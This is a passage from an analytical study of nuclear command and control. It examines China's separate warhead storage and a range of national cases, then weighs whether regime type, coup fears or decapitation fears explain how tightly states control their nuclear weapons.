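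China's policy of no first use, its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, offers a different explanation. A country that plans to fire only after an attack can be slow to launch, as long as enough of its missiles survive. Kristensen and colleagues think enough of China's would. China's launchers can hide in tunnels across vast mountain ranges, and a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of rising tension in which crews could fit the warheads. This explains well why separation is less of a disadvantage for China than it would have been for the United States. But Chinese officials have said privately that they might respond with nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hit their nuclear forces. The policy would also be just as compatible with storing warheads in the army's own bunkers, so it cannot explain why the custodians were outside the missile force until 1979.

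The size of the arsenal may also have mattered. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* describes command arrangements designed for a small force of land-based missiles. A few hundred warheads can be stored inside one mountain. But a small arsenal is the easiest to destroy in one strike, so by Feaver's reasoning about time pressure it should push leaders to spread the warheads out and delegate early. In 1969 Mao had a hostile superpower on his border and generals he did not fully trust, and he kept the warheads centralised. The arsenal's recent growth is a second test of whether its size explains central storage. According to the Pentagon, the stockpile has risen from about 250 warheads to more than 600 in roughly a decade, and nearly all of them still seem to be in storage.

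Slow missiles also fail to explain why China kept its warheads apart from its missiles in later decades, though they are the best explanation for the early American and Soviet arrangements. China showed its first solid-fuel mobile intercontinental missile in 2006. Crews can launch such missiles much faster than liquid-fuelled ones, yet the warheads stayed in their depots.

China may well have begun storing its warheads separately because it lacked locks. In 1964 the United States was still fitting its first PALs to weapons in Europe, and by Podvig's account the Soviet Union had nothing like them. A country without locks can deny a warhead to its crews only by withholding it. A lack of locks is a less likely explanation for the system today, because Sandia's first lock was a simple device and a country that builds missiles with several independently aimed warheads could surely make one. Too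 little is known about China's locks to say for certain whether they are good, but if they are, China has kept its warheads in storage anyway.

China's no-first-use policy and its tunnels together seem to explain how it could accept the risk of storing its warheads apart from its missiles. Distrust of the army best explains why the party also insisted on separate custodians, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

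### A store built for fewer warheads

In March 2026 the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, Matthew Bruzzese's study of the storage system, summarised in the Washington Times (2026). Bruzzese judged the central store well guarded and hardened but called it "a case of highly concentrated risk". An enemy could delay the whole force by blocking the single narrow road in and out. Warheads travel long distances, which exposes them to accidents and attack. Some facilities run outdated computers, and the custodians rely on foreign equipment such as American, Swedish, German and French protective suits and radiation sensors. Reported health problems among personnel point to lax procedures in the past. Stokes had earlier found veterans of the warhead units seeking compensation for illnesses that they blamed on radiation.

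The most serious problem is the workload. The number of missile brigades grew by about 35 percent between 2016 and 2021, and most of the new ones had nuclear or dual-purpose missiles. The number of warhead support units did not grow with it. Bruzzese asks whether a system designed for a much smaller force might break down if a crisis put heavy demands on it for long.

Bruzzese worked from public Chinese sources, so some of this is uncertain. Chinese military writers rarely use the word "warhead", preferring terms such as "special equipment" or "national treasure" that can mean several things, and the authorities have restricted open sources over the past two years. He also wrote for the American military, which has an interest in finding weak points. Kristensen and colleagues warn that estimates of China's forces often rely on one another without readers noticing. Stokes and Bruzzese read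 the same kind of material, so their agreement about the basic layout is weaker evidence than it seems.

If he is right about the road and the railways, negative control is also at risk. A government that fears losing access to its warheads early in a war has reason to move them out of storage while tension is still rising. More warheads would then spend longer on trucks and with brigades. Stokes had already pointed out that warheads are most vulnerable to theft and accidents when they travel.

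### Silos, submarines and early warning

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese nuclear modernization* (2019) reported that China kept all its warheads in storage. Kristensen and colleagues now write "nearly all". The table gives their estimates and the evidence on whether crews in each force have mounted warheads in peacetime.

| Force | Recent change | Evidence on mounted warheads |
|---|---|---|
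| Three silo fields in the northern deserts | 320 new silos; the Pentagon says crews have probably loaded more than 100 with missiles | Unknown whether the missiles carry warheads |
| Older silos and mobile intercontinental missiles | Silos for the liquid-fuelled DF-5 to rise from 18 to 48; new bases for mobile missiles | By long practice, crews would arm them in a crisis |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | About 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads | About 100 warheads assigned, thought to be in storage |
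| Submarines | Six boats, on near-continuous patrols since 2021 according to the Pentagon | Some US officials say in private that boats on patrol carry warheads; no confirmation |

A missile in a silo does not necessarily carry a warhead, and the size of China's stockpile does not show how many warheads crews have mounted. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and was on track to pass 1,000 by 2030. A year earlier it had predicted that many of those warheads would be "deployed at higher readiness levels". Kristensen and colleagues can match the current total to the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, but they found no widespread sign of loading in commercial satellite images. They conclude that China has probably made many warheads for missiles that are not yet in service. They do not give a figure for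 mounted warheads, because nobody outside the Chinese and US governments seems to have one.

The Pentagon sees signs that China wants to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as it detects an attack. Chinese writers call this an "early warning counterstrike". The signs are the silos, the satellites that watch for missile launches (probably five by early 2025) and a series of exercises. In a November 2021 exercise, instructors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander was supposed to evacuate but ordered an immediate launch. It is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit was nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues think the same evidence could just as well mean that China wants to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, with no plan to fire on warning alone.

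No train could bring a warhead from Shaanxi to a desert silo in the half hour before an enemy missile arrived, so a country that wants the option of launching on warning every day must keep some warheads on missiles permanently. A country that wants this option only in a crisis can fit the warheads when tension rises and remove them afterwards. If China did this, it would keep its tight control in peacetime but give up much of it at the most dangerous moment, as Soviet leaders planned to do with Perimeter.

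Construction at the silo fields may point to a compromise, with warheads stored near the missiles but not mounted on them. Builders finished two underground complexes at the Hami field in 2022 and 2023, and since early 2025 they have been tunnelling into a mountain beside the Yumen field's apparent headquarters. Kristensen and colleagues think these could be warhead stores, though they have found nothing similar at the third field, near Yulin. A local depot would cut the distance between warhead and missile from hundreds of kilometres to a few. If Base 67 controlled the depots, an officer who wanted to arm a missile would still need two organisations to cooperate. But the brigades at these fields probably mate warheads to missiles themselves, so a single depot and its guards would be the last obstacle.

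Even this compromise doesn't work for submarines, because a boat must carry warheads on patrol to deter anyone, which leaves them in the crew's hands for weeks. The Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services, and Kristensen and colleagues say that giving them to the navy in peacetime would be a significant change. They presume that China is working on ways to communicate with its submarines and to stop a crew from launching without an order. Patrols are still intermittent, and satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six boats in port or at the shipyard. If American officials' private remarks are right, though, China has already stopped storing a few of its warheads apart from their missiles and is relying on its crews and whatever locks it has. The United States, a democracy with far more experience at sea, operated its submarines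 for decades without requiring codes from outside the boat to launch.

Some sources say DF-26 crews can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one after loading the missile onto its launcher. One brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both missions. In a conventional war, the leadership would have to decide whether to send nuclear warheads to such a brigade while it was firing conventional missiles.

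### The purges

In July 2023 Xi removed the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, along with several other senior officers, after a corruption investigation. He replaced the top two with generals from the navy and the air force. In October he removed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who also sat on the Central Military Commission. Lizzi Lee said in *The Significance of Xi Jinping's Shake-Up in China's Rocket Force Leadership*, an interview with a specialist from the US National Defense University, that the changes had raised questions about "potential disloyalty" as well as corruption. No public evidence of a plot has appeared, but a leader worried about cliques would choose outsiders like these, who had no network in the missile force.

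The purges then reached more senior officers. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Wang Houbin, a navy officer who had taken command of the Rocket Force two years earlier. *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, lists the commander's post as vacant. In January 2026 the ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. By then only Xi and one other member remained of the commission's original seven.

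Corruption in the Rocket Force harmed positive control first. According to press reports in early 2024, American intelligence analysts had concluded that some silo lids did not open well enough for the missiles to launch. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs. A jammed lid blocks authorized launches as well as rogue ones, so it is a poor safeguard.

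The effect on custody is harder to judge. Kristensen and colleagues argue that, because of the purges, Xi is unlikely to hand warheads to the military in normal times. That is plausible, and the hypothesis about regime type predicts it, since Xi would be giving up the readiness his new silos were built to provide. But it is an inference about what Xi thinks, and he may equally have purged the Rocket Force so that he could trust it with mounted warheads. If satellites or officials eventually reveal warheads at the silos while the purges continue, the distrust explanation will look much weaker.

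Every stage of the Chinese alert sequence depends on orders from the commission. The emptying of the commission leaves fewer people who could misuse its authority, but also fewer who could replace Xi if he died or lost contact in a crisis. China has never said who may act for the chairman, so the custodians at Baoji might then have to decide for themselves whose order to obey.

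## 1961–2026: What smaller nuclear powers chose

The best-documented military revolt near a nuclear device took place under an elected president. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers while engineers in the Sahara were preparing a bomb for a test. Regime type doesn't neatly predict the choices of other small nuclear powers either. Britain, a stable democracy, gives its submarine crews everything they need to fire, and North Korea, a dictatorship, has promised automatic retaliation by law.

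The evidence on these countries is uneven. Some comes from laws, records of the time or testimony from several participants, and some from official claims that outsiders cannot check. Analysts have inferred much of the rest from each country's strategy.

### A coup in Algiers and a bomb in the Sahara

In 1961 about 480,000 French servicemen were fighting a rebellion against French rule in Algeria. Officers had helped Charles de Gaulle to power in 1958 because they expected him to keep the territory, and many felt betrayed when he began to speak of a sovereign Algerian state. On the night of 21 April, four generals led by Maurice Challe took over Algiers. At the time, engineers at Reggan, in the Sahara, were preparing France's fourth nuclear test.

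In Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, Bruno Tertrais reconstructed what happened next, mostly from memoirs, interviews and recent French histories. The test site took its orders on experiments from Paris but answered to the army's Sahara command for its defence. By 23 April the general who headed that command had joined the rebels, and his headquarters was ordering every unit in the region to obey Challe. Challe also telephoned General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests and knew him from the air force. According to Yves Rocard, the physicist in charge of the programme's science, Challe asked Thiry not to explode the bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a noncommittal answer, and witnesses disagree about whose side he was on during the next day.

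The test was due on 1 May because the device needed more work. Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle decided on 22 April, within hours of learning of the coup, to bring it forward. The base commander at Reggan distrusted some of his troops, so he kept the armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. The technical director sent a heavily guarded but empty convoy to the firing tower, about 50 kilometres away, while an engineer carried the nuclear part of the device there in his Citroën 2CV. The bomb exploded at 6:05 on 25 April. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

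Writers on nuclear terrorism have often cited this test as a case of a government blowing up its own bomb to keep it from rebels. Tertrais thinks de Gaulle wanted to show who was in charge, as his defence minister and two aides said in interviews decades later. A president who feared capture would have ordered the engineers to destroy the device at once. Fear of capture did influence the men on the spot, but Tertrais judges that the bomb was never really at risk, because the rebels did not try to take it and could not have used it as a weapon. The machinery for assembling the bomb was in the tower, and nobody had designed the bomb to be moved and set off at will.

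The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas is less sure that the risk was low. In *France* (2019), a study of French nuclear command, he points out that Tertrais relied on secondary sources and a few interviews, and that archives may reveal dangers nobody has noticed. The site's dedicated guard was a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes. It is fairly well documented that de Gaulle hurried the test, but the account of his motive comes from his colleagues, and the low risk is Tertrais's inference.

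### French gendarmes and French codes

France had no usable nuclear force in 1961, so its leaders could take the putsch into account when they built one. They gave the job of guarding the warheads to the gendarmerie, a military force that does police work and is separate from the army, navy and air force. A special branch, the GSAN, answers to the defence minister for the warheads' physical safety. According to Pelopidas, the operations centre in Paris must authorize the gendarmes to release warheads for aircraft, under a two-person rule. A gendarme guards the aircraft and its warhead and certifies to the minister that the nuclear core is there.

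A training text of the Gendarmerie nationale quotes the article of the defence code that gives the force a part in the "control and security" of nuclear weapons. In a circular, the French Ministry of Defence (2009) distinguished gendarmes posted to the GSAN from those whose own units carry out missions for it. The link to the putsch is an inference from the order of events, but the recollections of a gendarmerie officer who served in Algiers give it some support. He wrote that his unit had hidden powerful radios in its barracks, on frequencies unknown to the army, and that these were the government's only connection with Algeria when the putsch began. If he is right, de Gaulle's government was already using gendarmes as a safeguard against the army.

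Only the French president can order nuclear use. A 1964 decree gave him this power over the strategic air force, and a 1996 decree formally extended it to all French nuclear weapons. Former presidents and their military advisers have said that the president holds half of the code and his private chief of staff holds the other half. The chief of the defence staff then authenticates the order. Tertrais has written that no French weapon can detonate without a code and that submarine captains have never been able to launch armed missiles on their own.

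These are official claims, or close to them, and Narang lists France as "probably" giving its crews the ability to fire in peacetime. Pelopidas concludes that no outsider knows how the chain of command works on board a French submarine, because France has no freedom of information act, a 2008 law lets the government keep nuclear documents secret forever, and the people who know the system have a duty to make it sound reliable.

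Fear of decapitation shaped French arrangements too. If the president cannot act, authority passes to the prime minister, then to the defence minister and then to people on a secret list. In 1964 Georges Pompidou, then prime minister, told the National Assembly that the list had to include a qualified person who might be outside Paris. When a documentary drew attention to this person in 2016, a former defence minister objected that an unelected person could order the deaths of hundreds of thousands. The speaker of the Senate said he had never heard of the procedure.

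When Pompidou died in office in 1974, France lost positive control of its nuclear weapons but kept negative control. According to an air force general, the strategic air force received a message telling it to ignore any order from the presidency, because the president was dead and nobody knew where the code was. The story goes that the code was in his safe, and that a locksmith from the intelligence services had to open it because Pompidou had changed the combination a week earlier. In 1966, negative control had failed. A short circuit produced a false take-off order on a screen at the Orange air base, and a pilot took off with a nuclear bomb. He ignored the first calls to return because they didn't follow the procedure, waited in the air for an order to attack, and came back when his fuel ran low. De Gaulle's chief of staff admitted in his memoirs that he had never told the president about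 it.

### Britain does without coded locks

Britain faced the same enemy as France, at a similar distance, but did not put coded locks on its own weapons. Tertrais, citing BBC research, notes that airmen armed the WE-177 bomb, in service until 1998, by turning a bicycle lock key. The Royal Navy had resisted stronger controls in the 1960s, arguing that its officers would not defy clear orders. Commanders of British missile submarines can still launch without outside input because, according to Narang, the boat carries all the information needed.

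A crew must still cooperate to fire, and the prime minister alone has the authority to order it. But the prime minister can also delegate the decision to a submarine commander. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders, who keep it in a safe and open it only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter may order retaliation, forbid it or leave the decision to the commander. The practice is well attested, and much of what the public knows about it comes from former officials who spoke to the BBC for *The Human Button*, a 2008 documentary. There is little evidence of what the letters say, because nobody publishes them and officials destroy them unread when a prime minister leaves office.

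Tertrais adds that Britain also had some form of predelegation in the 1950s. British governments accepted these arrangements, presumably because a Soviet strike would probably have destroyed London with little warning, and they had no reason to expect a naval officer to overthrow them.

### India and Israel leave the parts with civilians

India and Israel, both democracies, went much further than Britain or France to keep complete weapons away from their armed forces. In India, civilian agencies hold the warhead components. In January 2003 India announced that only the civilian political leadership could authorize a nuclear strike, through a Nuclear Command Authority whose political council the prime minister chairs. The same announcement approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation but did not name anyone in them. These official statements describe who has authority, but not where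 the components are on a given day.

India's army has never attempted a coup, so fear of one is a poor explanation for the separation. India's no-first-use pledge made separation practical, as China's did. The arrangement is changing. In 2018 India announced that the submarine *Arihant* had completed its first deterrence patrol. A submarine on such a patrol cannot deter anyone unless it carries assembled weapons, so some Indian warheads have probably left civilian hands, at least for the length of a patrol. Narang thinks India may also give the military weapons early in a crisis.

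Israel has never said that it has nuclear weapons, so nearly everything about its arrangements is reported or inferred. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019), by the leading historian of the programme, describes a strict physical and organisational separation between nuclear parts and the military aircraft and missiles that would carry them. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, put the programme under civilian control, outside the army, in the 1950s. At a small conference in 1962 he decided that the army would remain a conventional force. In Cohen's reading, that meeting left nuclear weapons as an insurance policy held by the prime minister.

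To pursue Israel's nuclear project, Ben-Gurion bypassed most of his cabinet, parliament's oversight and the ordinary budget, and raised much of the early money outside the state. Cohen calls the project "a nondemocratic state within a democratic state". *Israel nuclear program has less oversight than other democracies*, a newspaper article (Bob, 2017), reports a study that reached a similar conclusion, but Cohen co-wrote that study, so it isn't independent support. Israel shows that an elected leader can want very tight personal control over nuclear weapons for reasons, such as secrecy, that have little to do with elections.

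The system faced its first emergency in the crisis before the Six-Day War of June 1967. Cohen established, partly from an anonymous source, that Israeli teams improvised two or possibly three nuclear devices. Yitzhak Ya'akov, the colonel who linked the army to the weapons industry, told him in 1999 about a plan called Shimshon to explode one in an empty part of the Sinai desert if Israel faced destruction. One helicopter would carry the civilians and the device, and another would carry the soldiers, who were to set up links with both the prime minister and the chief of staff. Ya'akov remembered that almost everything else was improvised.

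A political crisis then made it unclear who was in charge. Levi Eshkol was both prime minister and defence minister until 2 June, when he had to give the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan. Three days before the war began, officials drafted a one-page paper dividing authority over the weapons between the two men. Later governments revised the rules several times, and Cohen questions whether Israel still keeps to the old separation.

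South Africa, which was a democracy only for its white minority, had a similar system in the 1980s. According to Narang, it kept its six weapons disassembled, and politicians, officers and scientists had to act jointly to put one together. He thinks Israel and South Africa could both wait to ready their weapons because the weapons were chiefly meant to frighten an ally into helping. A test or visible preparations during a losing war would be enough for that.

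### Pakistan's army guards its own weapons

Pakistan had successful coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999, so its civilian leaders had more reason than any others to want the weapons out of the army's hands, but they never managed it. When General Zia ul-Haq, the military ruler, died in 1988, the new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, kept the programme's secret files himself rather than give them to the elected prime minister. He handed them to the army when he had to retire in 1993. The prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but Tertrais writes that few experts doubt the military would have the final say. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 strengthened the military's position by reserving command of the strategic forces for an army officer, whom the prime minister appoints on the recommendation of the army's chief.

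Within the army, control appears strict in peacetime. According to Narang, Pakistan keeps warheads and missiles apart, which it can do because a sudden Indian attack without a preceding crisis is very unlikely. He infers that this would change quickly if India mobilised. Pakistan relies on short-range missiles called Nasr to stop Indian tanks, and those are useless if an Indian strike on Pakistani communications prevents permission to fire from reaching the batteries. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least this part of the force must be able to fire when communications fail. It isn't clear whether any physical lock would remain on a battery in the field.

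Pakistan may have taken a greater risk just after its 1998 tests. Narang thinks its crews may briefly have been able to fire nuclear weapons in peacetime. Within a year Pakistan was fighting India around Kargil, still without a dedicated command network.

Pakistan's custody of its warheads did not protect the knowledge of how to build them. In the 1990s the network run by A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led the country's uranium enrichment, copied three warhead designs and passed at least one to Libya. Militants have also attacked military sites that outsiders link to nuclear weapons. Yet Feroz Khan, in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's collection, argues that coups and changes of government endangered the weapons less than many people feared. That is plausible because when the army chief seizes power, the weapons stay with the people who already had them, and no separate guard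 has to decide whom to obey. Pakistan's system protects the weapons from militants and junior officers, but it does not protect an elected government from the army.

### Standing orders in Iraq and North Korea

Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but he had chemical and biological warheads for missiles that could reach Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that missile crews had advance authority to fire them if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. The officials disclosed the most after August 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected and made denial pointless. American investigators also published a recording of a January 1991 meeting in which Saddam tells his aides to have the weapons ready and says that if the officers no longer hear his voice, they will hear somebody else's and should obey it.

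Two kinds of evidence therefore support the claim, although neither is a signed order. Saddam feared his own officers but still wanted Iraq to retaliate even after he was gone. The condition he set never arose, because the United States did not use nuclear weapons and the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so we cannot tell from this case whether the crews would have obeyed. Saddam may also have meant only Iraqis to believe the threat, since he gave his enemies little chance to learn of it and an order they did not know about could not deter them.

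North Korea made its threat of automatic retaliation public in a law that its parliament adopted in September 2022. Under the law, the nuclear forces obey only Kim Jong Un, who has "all decisive powers" over them. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. South Korea had been openly preparing to strike the North's leaders in a war, so the law was probably meant to deter such a strike.

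The law's text is documented, but the only evidence for the arrangement it describes is official claims. "Automatically" may refer to a machine resembling the Soviet Perimeter system, or to officers with standing orders, which would be ordinary predelegation. The law's trigger is also looser than the one for the British letters, because it requires only that command be in danger. Command in danger can recover, and somebody has to judge how much danger is enough. North Korean media have since reported exercises with a management system called the "nuclear trigger", which shows that Kim wants foreigners to believe in it.

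Three years before the law, Narang guessed that North Korea would hold its weapons tightly in peacetime and give crews the ability to fire early in a crisis. He repeated a rumour that the country once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear orders. He argued that a ruler who expects to lose contact as soon as a war starts could rationally let commanders fire. The law fits this guess but doesn't confirm it, because a government can pass such a law and still keep every warhead locked away.

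### Coups, decapitation and warning time

Fear of decapitation led governments of every kind to arrange retaliation in advance, and those arrangements differ mainly in how fast they have to work. A British submarine commander can stay hidden for weeks while he confirms that London has been destroyed. North Korean and Iraqi missile crews could lose their launchers within hours, which gives a ruler a reason to demand immediate retaliation. Advance orders also have an advantage for a dictator if they take effect only after a foreign attack on him. They give the enemy more reason not to kill him, and they are of little use to plotters at home unless the plotters can fake the attack.

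How quickly an enemy could attack explains much of which countries keep their weapons in parts. Israel feared Arab armies and Pakistan fears Indian tanks, and either attack would take days to prepare. India faces Pakistani and Chinese missiles that could arrive in minutes, but it has promised to absorb a first strike. Britain and France faced Soviet missiles and could not have assembled bombs after a warning. This pattern holds for both democracies and autocracies. The speed of attack better predicts where the parts are kept than who guards them.

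Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, criticized older explanations for drawing on American experience and leaving unclear which pressure prevails when two conflict. His later theory for these smaller states, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, uses three conditions: a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, the seriousness of domestic threats to the regime, and the autonomy of the military. Regime type is not among them. Military autonomy matters most for Pakistan, where civilians had good reason to fear a coup but the army was too strong for them to act on that fear.

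Tertrais counts nine states that built nuclear weapons and finds that four of them, China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union, have gone through severe political crises that affected control of the weapons. He leaves out Israel, which would make it four of ten. Autocracies and military-dominated states are over-represented among the four, but France can be roughly compared with Britain. Both were democracies threatened by the same Soviet missiles, and both came to depend mainly on submarines. France, whose generals had rebelled, put its warheads under a separate guard and says that it locks them with codes, while Britain trusted its officers. This suggests that the reason for tight control is coup risk rather than whether a state is a democracy.

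The comparison is suggestive at best. The evidence for the French codes is an official claim, and de Gaulle had other reasons to concentrate nuclear authority in the presidency. Tertrais links the 1962 reform, which let voters elect the president directly, partly to the legitimacy de Gaulle thought he needed to order nuclear use alone. De Gaulle might have insisted on the codes even if the generals in Algiers had stayed loyal.

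## 1992–2022: Does regime type explain who kept tight control?

Comparing France and Britain is weak evidence, because anyone can pick two countries that suit an argument. From 1992, political scientists looked for general explanations of nuclear control, and the best known of these do not use regime type. Counting the cases gives regime type little more support. Autocracies left warheads with separate custodians more often than democracies did, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and fear of a coup predicts separate custody equally well.

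### Optimists and pessimists

After the Cold War, scholars argued about whether new nuclear states would manage their weapons safely. Optimists such as Kenneth Waltz and Jordan Seng expected them to do at least as well as the superpowers had, because every state has strong reasons to keep its nuclear weapons secure. Pessimists, including Scott Sagan and Peter Feaver, replied that the superpowers' record was not reassuring and that poorer, less stable states would find it harder to keep their weapons safe.

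Optimists pointed to the absence of nuclear war, and pessimists to a long list of near-accidents. In a 2019 dissertation, Arceneaux objects that neither side had tested its claims on the countries in dispute, and that the pessimists could not say which new states would be careless. Regime type has little place in either argument, because optimists expected the danger of the weapons to make every owner careful, and pessimists expected all large organisations to make mistakes.

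Later pessimists did distinguish between regimes, and they expected dictators to be the worse custodians. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a collection of essays on the newer nuclear states, Narang and Sagan (2022) worry about personalist rulers who act out of paranoia and may lack the resources to keep their weapons safe. They describe a "personalist paradox" in which such rulers are more likely to want the bomb, because few people can restrain them, but less likely to succeed in building it, because their weak bureaucracies cannot sustain a large scientific project. Such bureaucracies would presumably also struggle to run depots, codes and inspections. The popular claim about autocrats also starts from a suspicious ruler, but it concludes that he will keep tight control of his warheads.

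### Arceneaux's three conditions

Arceneaux applies his three conditions in a fixed order to determine which pressure prevails. His theory covers every nuclear state except the United States and the Soviet Union.

The first factor is a nearby enemy with decisively stronger conventional forces. It could overrun the country quickly, so leaders want to threaten early nuclear use, and the threat is believable only if commanders can fire on their own. The second is a domestic threat to the regime, such as a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protest. This pushes leaders to keep the weapons away from rivals, because control of the bomb would be a sign of who governs. The army's autonomy matters only if neither threat is present. Officers prefer to hold the weapons themselves, without locks, because waiting for a code makes their plans uncertain. They will get this arrangement if the army appoints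 its own commanders and writes its own doctrine.

| Stronger conventional enemy nearby | Domestic threat to the regime | Army's autonomy | Predicted control | Countries he places here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not matter | Delegative | France to 1991 |
| Yes | Yes | Does not matter | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Does not matter | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
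| No | No | Low | Assertive | India, China |

Arceneaux used archives and his own interviews with officials and officers to trace how the systems in India, Pakistan and South Africa developed. South Africa is the most useful of the three cases. Its leaders trusted the army and depended on it to stay in power, so Feaver's rule that stable civil-military relations lead to delegation predicts loose control. Yet President P. W. Botha rejected plans for more advanced warheads, and civilians refused the army the offensive role it wanted. Arceneaux attributes this to fear for the survival of apartheid. That fear was real, but it is less clear why an uprising would make leaders withhold weapons from an army they trusted. Botha's own reasons were cost and his wish for a pure deterrent, which may be enough to explain his decision.

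Feaver's rule was wrong about India, Pakistan and South Africa. The theory that vulnerable arsenals lead to delegation was right only about South Africa. The theory that control depends on strategy, with states that plan to use nuclear weapons early delegating control and states that plan to use them late keeping it, was right about India and South Africa. It was wrong about Pakistan, which plans to use nuclear weapons first but keeps them under central control in peacetime.

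Arceneaux then checked the other countries briefly, leaving out North Korea for lack of data, and reported that his theory was right in seven of eight cases. Only seven countries remain without North Korea, so he apparently counts France twice, before and after 1991. His theory was therefore right for six of the seven countries. It was wrong about Israel, where it predicted delegation because the army was influential and the state was secure, but civilians kept the weapons.

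Some of the theory's successes depend on debatable codings. He treats France as free of domestic threats, though four generals had seized Algiers three years before its strategic air force entered service. If the putsch counts, the theory predicts conditional control. Gendarmes guard French warheads, which fits that prediction better than his account, in which commanders could fire without approval. He bases that account on the army's short-range missiles and on the submarines.

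He also judges that the Cultural Revolution did not threaten the Chinese regime, because Mao came out of it stronger. Coding it as a threat would not change the prediction, because the theory predicts assertive control for China whether its regime was in danger or its army simply had little autonomy. He classes China as assertive, though its published alert sequence could also fit his conditional type. The theory is hard to prove wrong because it can reach the same prediction in several ways and there are so few countries to test it on.

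Arceneaux has changed his ranking of the causes. In *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux 2015), he compared India and Pakistan and found that foreign threats explained little and the army's role in politics explained the most. In his later dissertation, he ranks foreign threats first. He and Feaver have since reassessed the old theories, and they conclude in their chapter in Narang and Sagan's collection that the smaller powers responded to different pressures than the superpowers did.

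Regime type could still work through the second condition, if autocrats are more likely than elected leaders to face a coup or a revolt.

### When control passes to the crews

Narang ties the timing of delegation to what the weapons are for. The United States, Britain and probably France delegate in peacetime, and Pakistan and North Korea probably do so early in a crisis. Israel in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s would have waited until the middle of a losing war. China delegates last, possibly only after absorbing a nuclear strike. Its crews reportedly practise mating warheads under simulated nuclear attack.

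Regime type seems to fit the two ends of this range, with democracies at one and a one-party state at the other, but not the middle, where Narang tentatively places India beside Pakistan and North Korea and groups Israel with South Africa. He suggests that relations between party and army may be one reason China waits to delegate, but he also notes that China faces no severe conventional threat, so a democracy in its position might wait as long. He adds that waiting is expensive, because a government that delegates only after a nuclear attack needs communications that can survive one. A poorer dictator might want such communications but be unable to afford them.

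Narang calls much of this a hypothesis, and his groups, partly inferred from strategy, cannot be independent evidence that strategy determines control.

### Leaders who kept safeguards under threat

Several nuclear states strengthened their safeguards while foreign danger was rising or stayed high, although most scholars expect leaders to loosen safeguards when danger rises. In *Powers to Hurt*, Radzinsky (2020) argues that leaders can come to fear their own arsenals as much as their enemies. This fear comes from threats to a leader's political survival, which depend on the country's institutions, and from nuclear close calls, which make runaway escalation seem possible.

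The evidence comes from two paired studies of American and Soviet decisions, one on the years before the Cuban missile crisis and one on the effects of crises in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Radzinsky used declassified American documents and Russian-language sources, and found support for both risks. Pairing the two countries is a good design because they faced the same confrontation in the same years. But they also differed in wealth, geography and arsenal size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of regime type.

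Several decisions in the nuclear record fit this account. When an American invasion of Cuba seemed close, Malinovsky forbade Pliev to use his nuclear weapons. Truman kept the bomb from his generals during the Berlin blockade and admitted that the coming election had influenced him, so political survival can favour tight control in a democracy too. Other decisions fit badly. Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept Eisenhower's advance authorizations even after the Cuban crisis, the most frightening close call of the Cold War. The Soviet Union began Perimeter in 1974, soon after the crises in Radzinsky's second study. The Strategic Air Command took the enabling codes out of its launch centres to save on crews.

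If Radzinsky is right, how tightly a government controls its weapons depends on what its leader stands to lose at home if one goes astray. An autocrat may well have more to lose, but an elected president facing a hostile Congress can have plenty to lose too.

### Fourteen country-periods

Each row of the table covers a period in which a country's arrangements stayed roughly the same, and years of transition are omitted. "Separate custody" means that, in peacetime, people outside the firing units held the warheads or essential parts of them. "Partly" means that this applied to only some of the force, or that the custodians belonged to the same service as the crews.

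| Country and period | Regime | Fear of a coup | Fear of decapitation | Separate custody | Locks | Predelegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–50 | Democracy | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| United States, 1958–62 | Democracy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| United States, 1963–91 | Democracy | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Britain, 1952–2026 | Democracy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
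| France, 1964–91 | Democracy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Claimed | None known |
| India, 1998–2018 | Democracy | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | None known |
| Israel, 1967–2026 | Democracy | No | No | Yes | Unknown | None known |
| Soviet Union, 1949–62 | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet Union, 1965–91 | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, date unknown | Yes, through Perimeter |
| China, 1964–78 | Autocracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | None known |
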